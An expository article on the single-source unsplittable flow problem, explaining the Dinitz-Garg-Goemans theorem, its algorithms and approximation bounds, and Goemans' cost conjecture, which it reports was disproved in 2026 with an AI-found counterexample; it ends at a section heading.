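# The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture on unsplittable network flows, up to its disproof in 2026

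## What is an unsplittable flow, and why is it hard to find one?

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, or Goemans' conjecture for short, is a statement in combinatorial optimisation about networks in which one source supplies several terminals. If the goods for a terminal can be split between routes, a computer can find the cheapest plan quickly. But often a shipment has to stay whole. *Unsplittable Transshipments* (Debgupta, Morell and Skutella, 2026) gives the examples of optical networks, which need special equipment to split a signal over several paths, and freight, where dividing a load between routes is often impractical.

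Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) proved in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* that any plan with split shipments can be turned into one without them, without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest shipment. Goemans conjectured that this is possible without raising the cost. The conjecture remained open until July 2026, when Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample with only seven vertices. He had obtained it from ChatGPT with four short prompts, which *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reprints.

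### A warehouse, two depots and three shops

A directed graph consists of points, called vertices, and one-way links between them, called arcs. One vertex is the source s. Some others are terminals t_1, …, t_k, and each terminal t_i has a demand d_i > 0, the amount it must receive from s. The largest demand is d_max. Each arc a has a cost c(a) ≥ 0 for each unit it carries, and it may have a capacity cap(a), the most it can carry.

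Suppose a warehouse s supplies three shops through two depots, v and w. Shop t_1 is reachable only through v, shop t_3 only through w, and shop t_2 through either. The shops need 3, 3 and 2 tonnes. Each of the two roads out of the warehouse can carry 4 tonnes. Sending a tonne costs 1 on the road to v and 2 on the road to w. The roads from the depots to the shops are free and can carry 3 tonnes each.

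Eight tonnes must leave the warehouse, and the two roads out of it can carry exactly eight, so both must be full. The only possible plan sends t_2 1 tonne through v and 2 through w. If the shipment to t_2 has to stay whole, all 3 tonnes must go through v or all 3 through w, and either choice exceeds the capacity of a road.

| Arc | Capacity | Cost per tonne | Load, t_2 split | Load, t_2 through v | Load, t_2 through w |
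|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → v | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| s → w | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| v → t_1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v → t_2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| w → t_2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| w → t_3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost | | | 12 | 10 | 13 |

Sending everything for t_2 through w overloads a road by only 1 tonne but costs more than the split plan. Sending it through v overloads a road by 2 tonnes but costs less than the split plan. Since d_max is 3 here, the plan through v meets both conditions in Goemans's conjecture: no road gains more than d_max, and the cost does not rise.

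In general, a fractional flow sends an amount f_i(P) ≥ 0 along each path P from s to t_i, and for every terminal these amounts add up to d_i. The load x(a) on an arc is everything that crosses it:

x(a) = Σ f_i(P), summed over all terminals t_i and all paths P to t_i that contain a.

The cost is c(x) = Σ c(a)·x(a), summed over all arcs.

One usually writes down only the loads x, not the paths. The loads must balance, so inflow minus outflow equals d_i at a terminal t_i and zero at any other vertex except s. The loads do not show whose goods are on which arc. Cho and Wein, in *Unsplittable Flows*, give the example of a shipper of apples, bananas and oranges who knows only how many pieces of fruit travel along each route. Still, one can always break the loads up into paths from s, discard any flow that goes round in circles, and assign the paths to the terminals until each has its demand.

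An unsplittable flow picks a single path P_i for each terminal and sends all of d_i along it. Its load on an arc is

y(a) = Σ d_i, summed over those terminals t_i whose path P_i contains a,

and its cost is Σ c(a)·y(a). One can also add this up shipment by shipment, as Σ d_i·c(P_i), where c(P_i) is the sum of the unit costs along the path. In that form it is plain that cost alone is no obstacle. Without capacities, each shipment would simply take a cheapest path. The trouble comes from shipments that compete for the same arcs.

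### Why splitting makes it easy

A fractional flow that fits within the capacities exists exactly when the cut condition holds. This condition requires that, for every set S of vertices that excludes the source, the total demand of the terminals in S is at most the total capacity of the arcs entering S. It is necessary because whatever S consumes must come in from outside, and sufficient by the max-flow min-cut theorem of Ford and Fulkerson. In the warehouse example, the set of all vertices except s demands 8 tonnes, which is exactly what the roads into it can carry. If t_3 needed 3 tonnes instead of 2, the set would demand 9 tonnes and the condition would fail.

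A network with n vertices has 2^(n−1) such sets, but there is no need to check them all. Cho and Wein describe the standard shortcut, which is to add a new vertex, draw an arc of capacity d_i to it from each t_i, and compute the maximum flow from s to the new vertex. The demands fit if and only if this flow fills all the new arcs. There are also fast standard algorithms for finding a minimum-cost fractional flow.

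The other classical fact is the integrality theorem, which Skutella states in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*. If the cut condition holds and all demands and capacities are multiples of some unit, then some minimum-cost fractional flow has a load on every arc that is a multiple of that unit, and an algorithm can find this flow in polynomial time.

The argument is short and recurs in several later proofs. We set the unit to 1 and take a cheapest flow in which some loads are fractional, meaning not whole numbers. Inflow minus outflow is a whole number at every vertex, so a vertex that touches one arc with a fractional load must touch another. We can therefore walk along these arcs, ignoring their directions, until the walk closes into a loop. If we add a small amount of flow to the loop's arcs that point along the walk and subtract the same amount from those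 that point against it, every vertex stays in balance. The cost changes in proportion to the amount, so pushing flow around the loop in at least one of the two directions does not raise it. We push flow in that direction until some load on the loop reaches a whole number. No load has passed a whole number, so none has exceeded its capacity. Each round makes at least one more load whole, so all loads are whole after at most as many rounds as there are arcs.

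Morell and Skutella (2021), in *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds*, quote a stronger form. If the demands are whole numbers, any fractional flow x is a convex combination (a weighted average with nonnegative weights) of whole-number flows, each of which only rounds the loads x(a) up or down.

The problem is easy when every terminal has the same demand d. An unsplittable flow then puts a multiple of d on every arc, so rounding all capacities down to multiples of d doesn't rule out any unsplittable flow. If the cut condition fails after the rounding, no unsplittable flow fits. If it still holds, the integrality theorem gives a minimum-cost flow in multiples of d. To get one path per terminal, one follows arcs carrying flow from s to a terminal that has no path yet, removes d units along that path, and repeats until every terminal has one.

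The same argument proves Goemans' conjecture for equal demands. Given any fractional flow x, let the capacity of each arc a be x(a) rounded up to a multiple of d. The theorem gives an unsplittable flow that costs no more than x and carries less than x(a) + d on each arc a.

The argument fails when demands are unequal, because whole-number loads don't guarantee that each shipment stays in one piece. In the warehouse plan, the goods come in lots of 3 and 2 tonnes and every load is already a whole number, but the 3-tonne shipment to t_2 is still split into pieces of 1 and 2 tonnes.

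### Why unequal shipments make it hard

Deciding whether an unsplittable flow fits within given capacities is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it, one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the input size, would give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. The proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into a tiny network.

Dinitz and colleagues encode Partition, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum, in a network with only two parallel arcs. The numbers are demands at a single vertex t, and each arc runs from s to t with a capacity of half the total. Each demand must be sent along a single arc, so they all fit exactly when the numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. The demands 3, 3 and 2 don't fit, because no group adds up to 4, but a fractional flow can satisfy them by splitting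 one demand between the arcs. The only difficulty in this network is packing the demands into the arcs, while larger networks also involve a choice of routes.

When arcs have costs, finding a cheapest unsplittable flow includes the Knapsack problem as a special case. The Knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. In Skutella's network, each item is a terminal whose demand is the item's size. An arc leads from s to each terminal, and its cost per unit is the item's value divided by its size, so sending the whole demand along it costs exactly the item's value. The demand can instead travel for free through a shared vertex v, and the arc from s to v has the capacity of the bag. The items routed through v are the ones in the bag. Every other item adds its value to the cost, so the cheapest unsplittable flow leaves out as little value as possible.

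Suppose a bag has size 10 and there are three items, of sizes 6, 5 and 5 and values 9, 7 and 7. The cost of a flow is the value left out of the bag. The cheapest fractional flow puts the first item and four fifths of another in the bag and costs 8.4. The cheapest unsplittable flow puts the two items of size 5 in the bag and costs 9, so keeping the items whole raises the cost when the capacity is strict. If the bag may hold 11, the first item fits with one of the others and the cost drops to 7, which is less than the fractional flow's 8.4. Goemans' conjecture amounts to the claim that, if an overload of d_max is allowed, there is always an unsplittable flow that costs no more than the fractional one.

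Some scheduling problems can be written as unsplittable flow problems on a two-layer network. Each job j takes time p_j and can run only on certain machines, and the problem is to decide whether all the jobs can finish by time T. Dinitz and colleagues draw an arc of capacity T from s to each machine, and an arc of unlimited capacity from each machine to every job it can do. Each job is a terminal with demand p_j. A single path from s to a job passes through exactly one machine, so the load on the arc into a machine is the total time of its jobs. An unsplittable flow therefore fits within the capacities if and only if some schedule finishes by time T. The warehouse example is a network of this kind, with the depots as machines and the shops as jobs of 3, 3 and 2 hours. The best schedule takes 5 hours, but it would take only 4 if jobs could be split between machines.

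For scheduling, Skutella deduces from earlier work by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an overload less than 3/2 times the smallest possible. He raises this factor to about 1.618 for networks in which some demands exceed some capacities.

### What Kleinberg asked in 1996

Jon Kleinberg introduced the single-source problem in a conference paper, *Single-source unsplittable flow* (1996), and in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Approximation algorithms for disjoint paths problems* (1996), which Goemans advised. He started by asking whether there are paths from a source to each of k terminals such that no two share an arc. Menger's theorem answers this completely. This is the case in which all demands and capacities equal 1, and it is easy because the demands are equal. Kleinberg then let each demand be anything up to 1, while requiring every capacity to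 be at least 1.

Under this convention, any single shipment fits on any arc, and most later work keeps the convention. Comparing unsplittable flows with fractional ones by a factor requires some such assumption. Without one, a demand of 10 could split over ten separate routes of capacity 1, but sending it whole would put ten times the capacity on a single route.

Since an exact answer is out of reach, Kleinberg asked how close one can come, and he measured closeness in three ways:

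- Congestion is the smallest factor, at least 1, by which one must multiply all capacities for an unsplittable flow to fit.
- The number of rounds is the smallest number of groups into which one can divide the terminals so that each group, taken alone, has an unsplittable flow within the capacities.
- The routable demand is the largest total demand that one can serve unsplittably in a single round, leaving the other terminals out.

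For the warehouse, the congestion is 5/4, because the better of the two plans puts 5 tonnes on a road with capacity for only 4. Two rounds are enough to deliver everything. A single round can serve t_1 through v and t_2 through w, which delivers 6 of the 8 tonnes, or 75 per cent.

Before Kleinberg, the one general tool was the randomized rounding of Raghavan and Thompson. It picks one path at random for each shipment, choosing each path with probability equal to the share of the shipment that the fractional flow sends along it. The average load on each arc a is then its fractional load x(a), and the average cost is c(x). But a network has many arcs, and some will end up with more than their average load, so for congestion the method guarantees only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Kleinberg found algorithms with constant factors for all three measures, including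 a factor of 16 for congestion in directed networks.

### Two simplifications

Later work mostly drops the capacities and compares y directly with x. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023), in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, explain this as a worst case, where each capacity equals the load x(a). If y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max on every arc and x respects larger capacities, then y exceeds those by at most d_max too. The allowance is the amount by which y(a) may exceed x(a), measured in multiples of d_max.

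One can also assume that the network has no directed cycle, which is a route that follows arcs forward and returns to its starting point. Suppose x sends flow around such a cycle. Subtracting the smallest load on the cycle from each of its arcs empties at least one arc. Each vertex on the cycle loses as much inflow as outflow, so all terminals still receive their demands. Deleting the empty arcs and repeating until no cycle is left gives a flow x' with x'(a) ≤ x(a) on every arc a.

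Swamy, Traub and colleagues point out in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (2025) that any unsplittable flow y that meets the bounds for x' also meets them for x. If y(a) ≤ x'(a) + d_max, then y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max. If y costs no more than x', it also costs no more than x, because removing flow cannot raise the total cost when costs are nonnegative. The assumption is useful because an algorithm that walks forward along the arcs is then sure to stop.

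This reasoning works only when y has upper limits but no lower ones. If y must also not fall too far below x, subtracting flow from x changes the problem, and Traub and colleagues give an example where no suitable y exists. In it, a single demand d is split equally between an upper and a lower branch. On each branch, the fractional flow also circulates around a triangle until the triangle's arcs carry (λ+1)·d, for any chosen λ. An unsplittable flow must send the whole demand along one branch, which leaves the triangle on the other branch with no flow, more than λ·d_max below its fractional load. Conjectures with lower limits therefore have to exclude directed cycles.

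## What did Dinitz, Garg and Goemans prove?

The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem leaves costs aside. For every fractional flow x, there is an unsplittable flow y that uses only arcs with x(a) > 0 and on each of them satisfies

y(a) < x(a) + d_max.

Dinitz and colleagues presented the result at a conference in November 1998 and published the full proof the next year. The allowance does not depend on the number of arcs, whereas the guarantee from randomized rounding gets worse as the network grows. In the warehouse example, the theorem guarantees a plan with less than 7 tonnes on each road out of the warehouse. Both unsplittable plans meet this bound.

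The proof yields a slightly sharper statement. For any arc a, the shipments that y sends over a, except the largest, add up to less than x(a). This implies the theorem, because putting the largest shipment back adds at most d_max. It also has consequences for particular arcs. If only small shipments use an arc, the overshoot is less than the largest of them, however big d_max is. If x(a) is no larger than the smallest demand, at most one shipment can use a, since with two, leaving out the largest would still leave at least x(a).

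After hearing of the theorem, Leonid Zosin strengthened it in another way. He showed that if one raises any single demand to d_max without changing x, there is still an unsplittable flow for the new demands with less than x(a) + d_max on every arc a.

Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had already shown something similar for the two-layer scheduling networks. If the jobs can finish by time T when machines may share them, they can finish by T plus the length of the longest job with each job on a single machine. The 1999 theorem extends this to every single-source network. Dinitz and colleagues say their method differs from the earlier ones even on scheduling networks.

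### The 1999 algorithm

The algorithm moves each terminal backwards along one arc at a time until the terminal reaches s. The shipment's path is the terminal's route in reverse. Throughout, the algorithm maintains a flow f that meets the demands of all terminals not yet at s, at their current positions. At the start, f = x and the network has no directed cycles. The algorithm deletes an arc when its load falls to zero.

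Dinitz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with four vertices, s, u, v and w. Terminal t_1, at v, needs 7 units, and terminal t_2, at w, needs 4. The table shows how the loads change during the run.

| Arc | x | f after the first shift | f after the second shift | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → u | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| s → v | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| u → v | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| u → w | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
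| v → w | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The algorithm starts with a preliminary phase. If some arc into a terminal's vertex carries at least the terminal's demand d_i, the shipment can arrive on that arc, so the algorithm moves the terminal to the arc's starting point and subtracts d_i from the arc's load. It repeats this as often as it can. In the warehouse, this phase alone brings t_1 and t_3 back to s. In the four-vertex network, no terminal moves, because no arc into v carries at least 7 and no arc into w carries at least 4.

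Each remaining terminal now has a demand larger than the flow on any single arc into its vertex, so at least two arcs enter that vertex. The algorithm must now shift flow from one of these arcs to another, which raises loads, but only on what Dinitz and colleagues call singular arcs. An arc is singular if its endpoint and all vertices reachable from there have at most one outgoing arc each, so there is no choice of route after it. In the example, v has one outgoing arc and w has none, so every arc into v or w is singular. The arc s → u is not, because two arcs leave u.

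The algorithm then proceeds in passes. Each pass looks for a cycle, shifts flow around it and moves terminals.

To find the cycle, the algorithm starts at any vertex and follows arcs forward until no arc leads on. Flow enters this last vertex but does not leave it, so there must be a terminal there. The algorithm then goes backward, first along a different incoming arc and then along singular arcs, until it reaches a vertex with another outgoing arc. It follows that arc forward and repeats the process until it returns to a vertex it has already visited. In the example, a walk from u goes forward to w, backward through v to s, and forward to u again.

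The backward walk cannot get stuck at s. The flow on the arc by which the forward walk arrived also comes from s, and its route must separate from the backward walk at some vertex, which therefore has a second outgoing arc.

The shift lowers the load on every forward arc of the cycle by some amount ε and raises it on every backward arc by the same ε, which keeps all vertices in balance. Two limits determine ε:

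- ε_1 is the smallest load on a forward arc, because no load may become negative.
- ε_2 is the smallest value of d_j − f(a), taken over all backward arcs a and all terminals t_j at the endpoint of a that need more than a carries. This stops the shift as soon as an arc carries exactly what such a terminal needs.

The algorithm shifts by the smaller of ε_1 and ε_2. In the example, the forward arc u → w carries 2, so ε_1 = 2. The backward arc v → w carries 2 and t_2 has demand 4, so ε_2 = 4 − 2 = 2. The shift empties u → w, and the algorithm removes it.

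The algorithm then moves terminals backward along arcs. A terminal can move along a singular arc only if the arc's flow equals the terminal's demand, and along any other arc if the flow is at least the demand. If both kinds of move are possible, the algorithm chooses the singular arc. Each move subtracts the terminal's demand from the arc's flow, so a singular arc's flow drops to zero and the arc disappears after one terminal crosses it.

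In the example, v → w now carries exactly 4, so t_2 moves to v and the arc disappears. The arcs into v carry 5 and 6, more than t_2's demand of 4, but both are singular, so t_2 could move along one only if it carried exactly 4. For now t_2 stays at v with t_1. In the next pass the cycle goes forward from s through u to v and backward along s → v. Here ε_1 is 6 and ε_2 is 7 − 5 = 2. After a shift by 2, s → v carries 7 and t_1 moves along it to the source, while s → u and u → v carry 4 each and t_2 moves along them to the source. The shipment of 7 travels along s → v, and the shipment of 4 goes through u and v to w. The largest overshoot is 4, on s → v, and the theorem allows any overshoot below 7.

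The next pass may require a second incoming arc at a vertex where a terminal like t_2 remains although the incoming arcs carry more than its demand. Such a terminal can only have reached the vertex along a singular arc, which was the vertex's only outgoing arc and has since disappeared, so no other terminal can follow it there. Since more flow enters the vertex than this terminal's demand and none leaves, there must be another terminal at the vertex, and its demand is greater than the flow on any incoming arc. Therefore at least two arcs enter the vertex.

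An arc a overshoots by at most one demand because at most one terminal crosses it once its load can rise. During the preliminary phase, and afterwards until a becomes singular, its load never rises. Each terminal that crosses a in that time takes its demand out of the original x(a), so these demands add up to less than x(a), or to exactly x(a) if they use up the arc. Once a is singular it stays singular, because the algorithm never adds arcs. Shifts may now raise its load repeatedly, but the first terminal to cross it uses up the whole load, and the algorithm removes the arc. The shipments on a therefore either add up to exactly x(a) or consist of a group that adds up to less than x(a) plus at most one more. In both cases, leaving out one shipment brings the rest below x(a), which is the sharper statement.

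On a network with n vertices, m arcs and k terminals, the algorithm runs in O(nm + km) time, meaning at most a constant times nm + km. Each shift removes at least one arc, so the algorithm needs at most m shifts. To handle links that work in both directions, one replaces each link with two opposite arcs and cancels flow that runs both ways, so that the initial flow uses only one of the two. The algorithm ignores costs, and Skutella gives an example in which the total cost grows by an arbitrarily large factor.

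### Morell and Skutella's one-page proof

The 1999 algorithm starts from x and gradually moves each shipment onto a single path while keeping the overshoot small. Morell and Skutella's much shorter proof instead starts with any unsplittable flow, however badly it overloads the network, and reroutes one shipment at a time until the loads are acceptable.

We keep the fractional flow x fixed, again in a network without directed cycles. Given an unsplittable flow y, we call an arc a "open" if y(a) ≤ x(a), and a vertex v "reachable" if some path Q from s to v consists only of open arcs. If shipment i passes through a reachable vertex v, we can reroute it along Q to v and leave the rest of its path unchanged. Each arc a of Q carried at most x(a) before, so it now carries at most x(a) + d_i. The load on every other arc stays the same or falls, so rerouting never pushes an arc over the limit of x(a)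 + d_max.

Suppose two parallel arcs run from s to t, the shipments are 3, 3 and 2, and x = (4, 4). We start with all three shipments on the first arc.

| Step | Loads y | Open arc |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (8, 0) | second |
| Reroute the first shipment of 3 | (5, 3) | second |
| Reroute the other shipment of 3 | (2, 6) | first |
| Reroute the shipment of 2 | (2, 6) | first |

In the last step, the shipment of 2 is already on the open arc, so nothing changes. The result puts 6 on the second arc, within the limit of 4 + 3 = 7. This is not the best possible plan, since an earlier step gave (5, 3), which exceeds x by only 1. The procedure is designed only to stay within the limit.

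On parallel arcs, t is always reachable, because both flows carry the same total and so y cannot exceed x on every arc. In larger networks, the open arcs may not form a path from s to every terminal. Suppose we start in the four-vertex network with the shipment of 7 going through u to v and the shipment of 4 going through v to w. Then s → v carries 4 against x = 3, and u → v carries 7 against x = 6. Both arcs into v are overloaded, so v is not reachable. But w is reachable through u, and once we reroute the shipment of 4 that way, s → v is empty and v becomes reachable too. We can then send the shipment of 7 along s → v.

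Morell and Skutella's main lemma is that for any unsplittable flow and any vertex v, some finite sequence of rerouting steps makes v reachable.

The proof is by contradiction. For an unsplittable flow y, let X(y) be the set of vertices that rerouting can eventually make reachable, starting from y. A rerouting step never enlarges this set, since anything we can do after the step we could also have done before it, by taking the step first. Suppose the lemma is false. Among the flows y for which X(y) misses some vertex, choose one for which X(y) has as few vertices as possible, and call this set X. Every flow that rerouting can produce from y then has the same set X. For y and all these flows, three facts hold:

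- Every arc that leaves X is overloaded. Suppose that an arc a from v in X to w outside X were open. Reroute until v first becomes reachable. Rerouting adds load only to arcs on open paths from s, and no such path could contain a while v was unreachable. So a is still open, and w is now reachable along with v. But w is not in X, a contradiction.
- Some flow enters X from outside. The flow out of X minus the flow into X equals the total demand outside X, and this is true of x as well as y. At least one arc leaves X, because we may drop any vertex that no path from s passes through. By the previous fact, y sends more out of X than x does. So y must also bring more into X than x does, and hence more than zero.
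- Rerouting never increases the flow into X. The new piece of path Q lies entirely inside X, because all its vertices are reachable. If the old piece also stayed inside X, the flow into X doesn't change. If it left X and came back, the flow into X falls.

There are only finitely many unsplittable flows, so we can pick one with the least flow into X among those that rerouting can produce from y. Some shipment still enters X over an arc from w outside to v inside. We reroute until v is reachable. This rerouting adds no load to arcs entering X, and it cannot remove any because the flow into X is already at its minimum, so a shipment still uses w → v. The open path to v lies inside X, so rerouting this shipment along it would bring the flow into X below its minimum. This is impossible, so X must contain every vertex, which proves the lemma.

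To prove the theorem, we start with any unsplittable flow and take the terminals t_1, ..., t_k in turn. For each t_i, we reroute until t_i is reachable and then send shipment i along the entire open path. Every arc a on that path now carries at most x(a) + d_max, and later steps cannot push it above this limit because they add load only to open arcs. At the end, every arc used by a shipment is within the limit, and the other arcs carry nothing.

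The sharper statement also follows, with "at most" in place of "less than". When the procedure last added a shipment to an arc a, the arc was open, so the other shipments on it totaled at most x(a). The load on a can only have fallen since then.

On current knowledge, this is a much worse algorithm than the 1999 method. The lemma only guarantees that a sequence of steps exists. Morell and Skutella bound its length by arguing that making one more vertex reachable may take k + 2 phases, each about as long as the whole sequence before it. Over all n vertices this comes to O((k + 2)^(n−1)) steps, which is exponential in the size of the network. They conjecture that a sequence of polynomial length always exists. A variant of the approach also gave them a theorem on how far loads need to fall.

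### Why the allowance cannot be smaller

If a single shipment of size 1 is split equally over q parallel arcs, each arc carries 1/q. When the shipment has to stay whole, one arc carries all of it and exceeds its fractional flow by 1 − 1/q. This excess approaches d_max = 1 as q grows, so no allowance below d_max works for every x. One could object that these arcs are too narrow for the shipment if x(a) is the capacity of arc a.

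This objection does not apply to the instance of Dinitz and colleagues, because every arc in it has capacity 1 and no demand is larger than 1. The source has arcs to q intermediate vertices. From each of these, one arc leads to a terminal of its own with demand 1 − 1/q, and another leads to a shared terminal with demand 1. The fractional flow sends 1/q of the shared terminal's demand through each intermediate vertex, which fills all q arcs out of the source exactly. In an unsplittable flow, each of the smaller demands has only one possible route, so every arc out of the source has just 1/q of its capacity free. Sending the shared terminal's demand along any one of these arcs exceeds the arc's capacity by 1 − 1/q.

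With q = 4, the smaller demands are 0.75 and some arc must carry 1.75. As q grows, the overshoot approaches 1, which is d_max. So the theorem would be false with any smaller multiple of d_max.

The difficulty remains even when only one shipment is large. If we replace every demand of 1 − 1/q with p equal demands with the same total, then for large p all shipments but one are tiny, and the overshoot is still 1 − 1/q.

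### Congestion

The theorem has direct consequences for Kleinberg's three measures under his assumption that every shipment fits on every arc. That is, d_max ≤ c_min, where c_min is the smallest capacity.

If the cut condition holds, the theorem turns a fractional flow within the capacities into an unsplittable flow with

y(a) < cap(a) + d_max ≤ 2·cap(a),

so the congestion is below 2. Stavros Kolliopoulos and Clifford Stein had lowered Kleinberg's factor of 16 to 3.23 in 1997, and Skutella credits them with a factor of 3 in later work. The instance above has congestion 2 − 1/q, so 2 is the best factor one can guarantee by comparison with a fractional flow.

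If the cut condition fails, one first finds the smallest factor α by which the capacities must be multiplied for it to hold. No unsplittable flow can have congestion below α, since even a fractional one cannot. Applying the theorem to a fractional flow within the enlarged capacities gives an unsplittable flow with less than α·cap(a) + d_max on each arc a. If no demand exceeds any capacity, this is at most 2α·cap(a), so the congestion is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. When demands may exceed capacities, Dinitz and colleagues group demands of similar size and get within a factor of 5, improving on Kolliopoulos and Stein's factor of about 5.83.

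### Five rounds by copying the network

The bound on rounds needs another idea, because the flow in a round may not exceed any capacity. Dinitz and colleagues make several copies of the network with smaller capacities and apply the theorem to all of them at once. The overshoot then fits within the capacity they removed.

Scale all numbers so that c_min = 1, and suppose that the cut condition holds. Consider the demands of at most 1/2. Make two copies of the network in which every arc has half its original capacity. Add a new source with an arc to s in each copy and, for each terminal t_i, a new terminal T_i that both copies of t_i can reach. Half the original fractional flow fits in each copy, and together the two halves meet all the demands. The theorem gives an unsplittable flow in this doubled network with less than

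cap(a)/2 + 1/2 ≤ cap(a)

on either copy of an arc a. A path from the new source to T_i can never change from one copy to the other. So each copy gives a set of shipments that fit within the original capacities, and the small demands take two rounds.

For demands between 1/2 and 1, one uses three copies, each with a third of the capacity. If cap(a) is at least 3/2, each copy of a carries less than cap(a)/3 + 1, which is at most cap(a). If cap(a) is less than 3/2, each copy starts with a load of less than 1/2. Since every demand is at least 1/2, the sharper form of the theorem implies that at most one shipment can use each copy, and any single shipment fits within the original capacity. These demands take three rounds, so five rounds are enough for all demands. The best previous algorithm, by Kolliopoulos and Stein, could use up to 13 times the minimum number of rounds.

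If the cut condition fails, the same construction with more copies needs at most five times the smallest possible number of rounds. Let α again be the factor by which the capacities must be multiplied to restore the condition. If all demands fit into r rounds, they also fit together when we multiply the capacities by r, so r is at least ⌈α⌉. The construction uses ⌈2α⌉ copies for the small demands and ⌈3α⌉ for the large ones, which is at most 5⌈α⌉ in total.

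When all demands are equal, two copies suffice and so do two rounds. Demands that are close to equal can require three rounds. Dinitz and colleagues construct a network with 2n terminals of demand 1 − 4/n and three terminals of demand 1. It satisfies the cut condition, but a single round can serve at most n + 1 terminals, so two rounds serve at most 2n + 2 of the 2n + 3. Nobody seems to have closed the gap between three and five rounds, as Debgupta and colleagues still quote both numbers in 2026. Skutella notes that no fast algorithm can approximate the minimum number of rounds within a factor below 2 unless P = NP.

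If all capacities are whole numbers, the demands between 1/2 and 1 need only two copies. An arc of capacity 1 has a load of at most 1/2 in each copy, so at most one shipment uses it, and an arc of capacity p ≥ 2 carries less than p/2 + 1, which is at most p. With two more rounds for the smaller demands, that makes four in total. If the demands are also limited to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, three rounds are enough. By the integrality theorem, all demands of size 1 can be routed in one round, and the rest are at most 1/2 and take two.

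### Routing as much as possible in a single round

If five rounds deliver everything, the best one delivers at least a fifth of the total demand. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans improve this guarantee to 22.6 per cent by combining two methods that suit different sizes of shipment.

For small shipments they use a variant of the copying trick. Suppose we want to deliver a fraction p/q of the total demand, and no demand is larger than 1 − p/q. Make q copies of the network, put p/q times the original flow in each, and ask for every shipment p times. On each copy of an arc a, the theorem gives a load of less than

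(p/q)·cap(a) + (1 − p/q) ≤ cap(a),

so every copy is a valid round. The sharper form ensures that the p duplicates of a shipment end up in p different copies. This is because the arc from a copy of t_i to T_i starts with a load of only (p/q)·d_i, less than the shipment itself, so it can carry only one duplicate. Taken together, the q copies deliver the total demand p times over, and the best one delivers at least p/q of it. If no demand is larger than a tenth, for instance, a single round can deliver 90 per cent.

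When shipments are large this fraction becomes small, and it is better to treat them as if they were all the same size. Choose a size b below 1, ignore all demands above b, and round the others up to b. Also round each capacity down to a multiple of b, which leaves more than half of it. With equal demands, the integrality theorem finds the best selection of terminals. The original fractional flow, scaled down by a factor of about 2, still fits in the rounded network and gives each terminal more than half of its true demand. Comparing the best selection with this scaled flow shows that the selection delivers more than

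Σ d_i² / (2b), summed over all terminals with d_i ≤ b.

This sum is about half of the total if most of the demand comes in shipments close to size b, but tiny if the shipments are much smaller than b, because of the squares.

The algorithm runs both methods for many thresholds and keeps the best result. Both methods can do badly on the same mix of large and small shipments, but Dinitz and colleagues use linear programming to show that for every mix the best result exceeds 22.6 per cent of the total demand. They add that these two methods alone cannot give a better guarantee. Kolliopoulos and Stein had previously guaranteed 7.5 per cent of the largest amount that can be routed.

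For cases where the cut condition fails, Dinitz and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for flows that deliver only part of the demand. If a flow x delivers a share α_i of each demand d_i, then some subset of the terminals has an unsplittable flow that delivers at least Σ α_i·d_i in total and still satisfies the sharper bound on every arc. Using this idea, they come within a factor of 4.43 of the maximum demand that can be delivered in a single round.

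Dinitz and colleagues also describe networks that satisfy the cut condition but in which no single round can deliver more than 38.45 per cent of the demand, so no method can guarantee more. The best possible guarantee lies between 22.6 and 38.45 per cent, and Debgupta and colleagues report no improvement to either bound.

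## What exactly did Goemans conjecture?

Goemans' conjecture adds a condition on cost to the 1999 theorem. Take any network with one source, any demands d_i, any fractional flow x that meets them, and any costs c(a) ≥ 0. The conjecture is that there is always an unsplittable flow y with

y(a) ≤ x(a) + d_max on every arc a, and

Σ c(a)·y(a) ≤ Σ c(a)·x(a), summed over all arcs.

If every cost is zero, the second condition always holds and the conjecture reduces to the theorem. Otherwise the choice of y may depend on the costs. In the warehouse example, suppose that only the road to v costs anything. The shipment to t_2 must then go through w, because sending it through v would put 6 tonnes on the road to v, while the split plan puts only 4 there. If only the road to w costs anything, the shipment must go through v. So no single plan costs at most as much as the split plan under all prices,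 and Goemans did not conjecture that one exists.

Published versions of the conjecture differ in two details. First, Ge and colleagues require only that y exist, while Swamy and colleagues also require a polynomial-time algorithm to find it. If y exists, one can find it by trying every combination of paths, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of terminals. A proof of existence may not give a faster method. For example, Morell and Skutella's one-page proof of the theorem shows that y exists, but their only bound on the number of rerouting steps is exponential. An instance where no such y exists would disprove both versions.

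The other detail is whether y(a) may equal x(a) + d_max. The 1999 theorem has a strict inequality, y(a) < x(a) + d_max, but most statements of the conjecture allow equality. The strict version is harder to satisfy, so a network that refutes the version with equality refutes both. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) defines the two versions separately and uses Rybin's network to prove both false in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

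If the bound allows equality, even the largest shipment may travel along an arc with no fractional flow (x(a) = 0), which the theorem rules out. Deleting all such arcs before looking for y avoids this.

### Whose conjecture it is, and how old

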